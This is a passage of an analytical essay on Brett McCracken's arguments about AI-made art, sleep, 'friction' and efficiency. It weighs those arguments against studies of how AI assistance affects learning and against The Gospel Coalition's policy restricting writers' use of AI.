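McCracken enjoyed Holy Groove until he learned that AI had made it, and most people seem unable to recognise AI-made music by ear. The French streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97 per cent could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), participants heard three rock clips, two made by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

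Three clips in one genre are weak evidence for a claim about music in general. The 3 per cent pass rate is also oddly low. If passing meant labelling all three clips correctly, about one person in eight would have passed by tossing a coin for each. The choice of clips may have misled participants.

Many participants shared some of McCracken's unease. MusicRadar's *It’s now nearly impossible to detect whether a track is human* reports that 52 per cent felt uncomfortable at being unable to tell the difference. In The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025), 73 per cent wanted services to disclose when they recommend AI-generated tracks, but only 40 per cent said they would skip them entirely.

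People's listening habits are harder to interpret than their stated opinions. In November 2025 Deezer was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34 per cent of daily deliveries. By October 2026, when the company published *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, the number was nearly 90,000 a day and more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of their streams were fraudulent. Deezer keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, so its users seldom come across them by chance, and the low share of streams may not mean that the public has little appetite for AI music.

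On other services, some AI-made songs have done very well. Solomon Ray reached number one on Billboard's gospel digital song sales chart, according to Axios' *Synthetic soul* (2025), though so few people still buy downloads that a modest number of sales can top such a chart. "We Are Charlie Kirk", a gospel-style song released days after the activist's assassination, led Spotify's global viral list and gathered over 1.8 million saves, according to Musicology Now. Listeners choose to save a song, but some may have saved this one out of political loyalty or as a joke. Sales and saves also don't show how many people knew that AI was involved, and it was knowing this that put McCracken off Holy Groove.

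### Whether sport would be the last human art

McCracken contributed to The Gospel Coalition's *The AI Apocalypse*, a collection published in September 2026 that covers art, work, community and death. In an essay adapted from the same book, Watkin warns against a "humanity of the gaps", his term for the mistake of basing human worth on whatever AI cannot yet do. Theopolis Institute also criticised this mistake. Calling sport the last human art form risks repeating it, since robots may learn to skate. McCracken partly avoids the problem by predicting that people would not care about android athletes however good they became.

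McCracken's view of art gives him a reason to drop the word "last". If the human maker is what matters, a novel written by a person is still human art, however many novels AI writes. Collin Hansen, who edited the collection with Skyler Flowers, said in a talk for The Gospel Coalition that he wants his grandchildren to grow up with books that people write and read. People can keep writing such books, but readers may no longer be able to tell them apart from books written by AI.

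People in the arena could see for themselves that Hughes was skating, bleeding and shooting, an advantage of sport that McCracken's essay only hints at. Audiences at a play, a ballet or a concert by live musicians can be nearly as sure of who is performing. McCracken watched on a screen thousands of miles away, so he had to trust the broadcaster.

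## Sleep, slow work and the limits of efficiency

McCracken's *The Wisdom of Sleep*, published in August 2026, is about a limit that everyone reaches nightly, the need for sleep. He told Ken Berding, who interviewed him about the book, that his interest went back to a sermon he heard in 2010. He kept wondering why God would make people sleep for a third of their lives when God didn't have to.

### What sleep teaches

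McCracken looks for an answer in nature and Scripture, which Christians call God's two books. He expects them to agree because they have the same author. According to Wood (2026), in *Rest, God, and Us*, McCracken devotes the first part of his book to what sleep reveals about people and the second to what it reveals about God.

McCracken notes that, biologically, bodies and minds break down without sleep and repair themselves while nobody is consciously in charge. He interprets this through Scripture. Psalm 127 describes sleep as a gift from God, and Psalm 121 says that God never sleeps, so a person who goes to bed hands the world over to him. In *Sleep as an Act of Faith*, an excerpt from the book, McCracken describes this as practice in "surrendered trust". He also sees a small picture of death and resurrection in the way people lie down like corpses each night and get up again.

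McCracken's argument here rests mostly on Scripture. Sleep alone doesn't teach dependence, since mice and fruit flies sleep too, and a person can sleep well all their life and stay arrogant. It can remind people that they are dependent, but only if they already think of sleep in that way. McCracken could accept this, since he wrote the book to help people notice the reminder.

He told Berding that treating rest as "mere fuel" for work misses much of its meaning, because God made both and neither exists only for the sake of the other. Genesis supports this view, since God rests on the seventh day without being tired. If rest were only fuel, nobody would have a reason to refuse a pill that safely replaced sleep, but McCracken would have one. Still, he also treats sleep as useful when he dwells on its health benefits and recommends it as a lesson in humility.

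People can accept their limits and still get treatment. McCracken's first advice to people who can't sleep is to seek medical help, and his second is to pray. He says he has never really struggled with sleep himself.

In the chapter "Join the (Rest)istance", McCracken says he thinks going to bed is an act of resistance in a culture that prizes constant work, and he blames both human pride and technology that fills every free minute. In another excerpt, Gospel-Centered Discipleship's *Trustworthy Truth Tellers*, he adds that people can't rest when they don't know what to believe, and that AI-generated material online has made them more suspicious. But people now optimize sleep too. Someone who tracks her sleep with a ring so that she can work harder the next day isn't resisting that culture, even if she goes to bed on time. The Gospel Coalition's review of the book quotes McCracken's objection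 to treating rest as a wellness hack, so for him resistance must depend on why people rest as well as how long.

### Hummingbirds and bullet points

McCracken also argues that God is not a God of "brute efficiency". On The Gospel Coalition's podcast, he gave hummingbirds as an example, saying God made thousands of species. Ornithologists count about 360, but even that seems far more than anyone needs. He also said that God could have given people the Bible as ten thousand bullet points, but instead gave them poetry, apocalyptic visions and other strange genres. Kapic (2025), in *The Gospel of Inefficiency*, similarly argues that God's work in people's lives often takes a slower route.

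Whether something is efficient depends on its purpose. Bullet points deliver rules quickly, but if God wants people to know and love him, stories and poems may be faster. Hummingbirds are not obviously wasteful either, since many have bills that suit particular flowers, and they save energy on cold nights by letting their body temperature fall.

A larger problem is that God loses nothing by taking his time, while people have short lives and give up something else for every hour they spend on a task. McCracken's emphasis on human limits is therefore also a reason to save time. His examples make a reasonable case that faster isn't always better, but they don't show which slow tasks are worth the time.

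### When friction is worth keeping

McCracken told Watkin that friction, the effort or delay in a task, is not good in itself. He thinks people should keep friction that builds patience, diligence or an awareness of their limits, and get rid of friction that does nothing to form the person who goes through it. He regards solving such problems as part of the work God gave Adam and Eve. Watkin compared this to diet, an analogy he took from John Dyer. For most of history people struggled to get enough calories, and now many struggle not to overeat.

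Reading subscription terms is the easiest case among the tasks McCracken is glad to hand over. A person who would never have read them loses no practice by asking AI to flag anything worrying, and may learn something. The same task can be pointless friction or an education, depending on who does it. Summaries of long legal documents make sense for a tenant with a lease, but a trainee lawyer learns her job by reading such documents.

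Sound mixing is a less clear case. McCracken accepts AI here because he sees mixing as carrying out an artist's idea, and people in the music industry have told him AI saves money. But to a sound engineer, mixing is the craft. McCracken himself worries that artists who use AI for small things may end up using it for bigger ones.

He is firmer about sermons. A pastor who labours over a biblical text has to take it in and apply it to his own life before he preaches it. If AI wrote the sermon, the congregation might hear something just as good, but the pastor would have missed that preparation. In his Logos essay, though, McCracken was happy for pastors to use AI to parse biblical languages. Many pastors spend years learning Greek, and puzzling over a verb can make a reader slow down and notice something. By his own test, he would have to explain why pastors can skip that effort but not the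 effort of outlining a sermon.

On the morning of the interview, McCracken had read three chapters of Numbers, which he admitted was "not the most stimulating reading". ChatGPT could have summarised them in thirty seconds, but he thought a summary would have left him worse off. That is plausible if the summary replaces the chapters, but a reader lost among the census figures might use one to keep going, much as people use the introductions in a study Bible.

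The hardest case is Sarah, a 17-year-old from McCracken's church whom Watkin invented for the podcast. She loves drawing and wants to be an illustrator, but AI can produce better pictures than hers in seconds, and her Instagram feed is filling up with AI-generated Bible verse art. She asks why she should keep drawing or study art at college.

McCracken said he would first tell Sarah that he has had the same crisis as a writer. He would then say that making art matters first for the artist, because of who she becomes through it, and that art expresses what a person loves. These are good reasons to keep drawing but not to pay for art college, because Sarah could draw every weekend while training as a nurse. The only part of his answer that bears on her career is his suggestion that original human work may become more valuable as AI uses it up, and he said people could debate that.

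### The printing press

Watkin pressed McCracken by suggesting that someone in the Reformation might similarly have complained that printing made books too easy to produce and robbed people of the precious labour of copying them by hand. *In Praise of Scribes*, which the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote in 1492 and later had printed, argued that monks should go on copying.

McCracken agreed that the comparison was good. He thought copying had shaped the copyists spiritually and that its disappearance was a real loss. But printing also brought a new kind of friction, because it is hard to sit alone with a book and make sense of it.

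He concedes a lot by agreeing. The copyists lost a discipline, but far more people gained books, including the Bible, and few Protestants would undo that change. The friction test measures only the effect on the person doing the work, so it can't show why the change was good. A small church with no trained preacher might likewise gain more from an AI-written sermon than its volunteer pastor would lose by not writing one.

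McCracken's best reply would be that printing replaced copying by hand but left people to do the reading and thinking, whereas a chatbot can do those too. He would also need to say what new and useful friction AI brings. Checking its answers might be an example, but a user in a hurry can skip that.

### What happens to people's skills

Researchers can test McCracken's comparison of thinking to a muscle. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, it took place in about fifty maths classrooms over four ninety-minute sessions. Some students practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning. Practice grades rose by 48 per cent with the first and 127 per cent with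 the second. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. The second version largely avoided this harm.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect after only ten to fifteen minutes. The researchers ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, some participants could use GPT-5 while solving fraction problems, then lost access without warning. They solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked without AI. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints.

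Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem, the closest any of these studies comes to measuring patience. In a reading experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 8 per cent of the final questions, while the others skipped 1 per cent. But participants weren't penalised for wrong answers, and the test came immediately after the AI was removed, so some of them may simply have been annoyed.

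*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, suggests that how people use help matters more than how often they ask. The researchers gave logic puzzles to 124 adults, most of whom could accept a small penalty to have a simulated AI reveal part of the solution. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. After accounting for this and for initial ability, the researchers found no clear link between the number of requests and improvement.

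Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records from an online maths platform in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by about 25 per cent, again relative to graph problems. The records don't show which students used AI, and the test estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 per cent.

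Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were still ahead by 0.21, though that result is less certain. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. A handful had it do the work for them, and their essays scored very well, but their advantage disappeared when they wrote without AI a week later. Nearly everyone used the full 35 minutes, so AI changed how the students spent their time but saved them little of it, whereas students on the maths platform seem to have used AI to finish sooner.

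The largest trial also found a benefit. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited instructors who taught 7,200 students and helped them design AI tools for their own courses. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Most of the instructors had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, which, in McCracken's terms, restored useful friction. The trial was too small to show which features of the tools helped.

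These results fit McCracken's friction test better than his comparison with a wasting muscle. People tend to learn less when they hand the reasoning to AI, but those who use it to understand something often learn more than they would have without it. The studies mostly concern maths and other school or university subjects, so they offer Sarah little evidence about drawing, and none measured whether a pastor's faith suffers when he stops writing his own sermons.

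### Unmediated time

McCracken advises making room for time without digital media. He tries to spend the first half hour of each day reading the Bible or praying, with no devices, and suggests that others might prefer the last hour before bed. He goes for walks without his phone because he finds it easier to pray outdoors. He also warns against filling every wait at a bus stop with a podcast, even a good one.

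The inefficient habit he most wants to keep is daydreaming on a park bench, which he credits with some of his best ideas for articles and books. He also cites research on the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are more active when people aren't concentrating on a task, and says scientists increasingly think this state is important for mental health. But the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert reported in 2010 that people were less happy when their minds were wandering than when they were paying attention to what they were doing. People can also spend unmediated time lying awake worrying. McCracken takes his walks to pray, which may be why they do him good.

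### The Gospel Coalition's rule

The Gospel Coalition, McCracken's employer, has turned a similar view of slow work into policy. Sharper Iron's *Our Line in the Sand on AI* (2026) listed the announcement on 6 August, two days after *The Wisdom of Sleep* came out. The policy tells writers not to use AI to come up with ideas, organise them, write or do research beyond looking up basic facts. They may check spelling with it, but they should ask a person for any other editing, perhaps "an English-teacher church member". Editors will reject a submission if they confirm or suspect that AI generated part of it, and may remove a published article.

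The organisation argues that writers find something worth saying by working out an idea, which is the friction test again. It objects to AI editing for a different reason. Megan Hill, the managing editor, points out that a writer can now find the holes in an argument without showing it to anyone, and so misses hearing what another person thinks, which is sometimes painful. A human editor also saves the writer effort, but brings two people together in doing so.

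The Gospel Coalition accepts some uses of AI. Some of its staff use it at work, and the announcement mentions using it to code websites, clean up spreadsheets, recommend restaurants and plan a baby's first solid foods. It adds that even for some of these tasks, asking a knowledgeable friend might be more rewarding.

Critics accused The Gospel Coalition of gatekeeping as well as Luddism. Its follow-up article acknowledged that some of the writer's wisest friends thought the limits on research and editing went too far. Some critics predicted that the organisation would abandon the policy within two years, and others pointed out that its technical services depend on AI. The last objection is weak, because a magazine can use AI to run its website and still have people write its articles.

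Enforcement is a more serious problem. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, a detector flagged 6.6 per cent of the text written by students who were not allowed to use AI. Some of them may have cheated, but editors who reject work on suspicion will probably turn away some honest writers. The rule is also harder on people who write in a second language and don't know an English teacher.

### Who can afford to be slow

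The follow-up article best explains why good intentions may not be enough. It describes a 15-year-old with football practice, Scouts and youth group, whose classmates all use AI for their essays and whose school can't enforce its rules against it. It concludes that most teenagers in that position would use AI too. It compares this to baseball in the 1990s, when the first players to take steroids gained an advantage. Once enough players took them, the advantage disappeared, and players who wanted to stay clean felt they had to take steroids too to keep their jobs.

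Baseball addressed that problem by testing players and punishing those who failed, rather than by asking each player to be strong. If the comparison is right, the teenager needs a school that makes everyone write some essays by hand in class, and a phone-free walk will not help her much.

McCracken often says that companies profit from people's attention, but his advice on the podcast is almost entirely about what individuals can do. Christopher Jones, writing in Mere Orthodoxy, sees this as a general weakness among evangelicals, who tend to treat technology as a matter of personal choice and overlook the systems around it. He adds that doing things in person can be expensive and "doesn't scale". Liu and colleagues similarly call tutoring modes and limits on AI use "band-aids" while developers keep building systems that answer everything immediately.

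McCracken is better placed than most people to work slowly. He has said that AI can often match in five seconds what takes him days to write, but his employer wants the version that took days. An illustrator paid per picture may lose the job to someone who works faster with AI. A nurse on night shifts can't sleep when it gets dark, and a worker whose manager sends messages at six in the morning may not be able to keep a half hour free of devices.

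The review of *The Wisdom of Sleep* quotes McCracken's phrase "a ministry of spreading rest", by which he means protecting other people's rest as well as one's own. He could take this further on biblical grounds, because the Sabbath command in Deuteronomy 5 requires the head of a household to let his servants, animals and resident foreigners stop work too. The duty falls on the person with the power to make others work, which today would include a manager who sends work messages.
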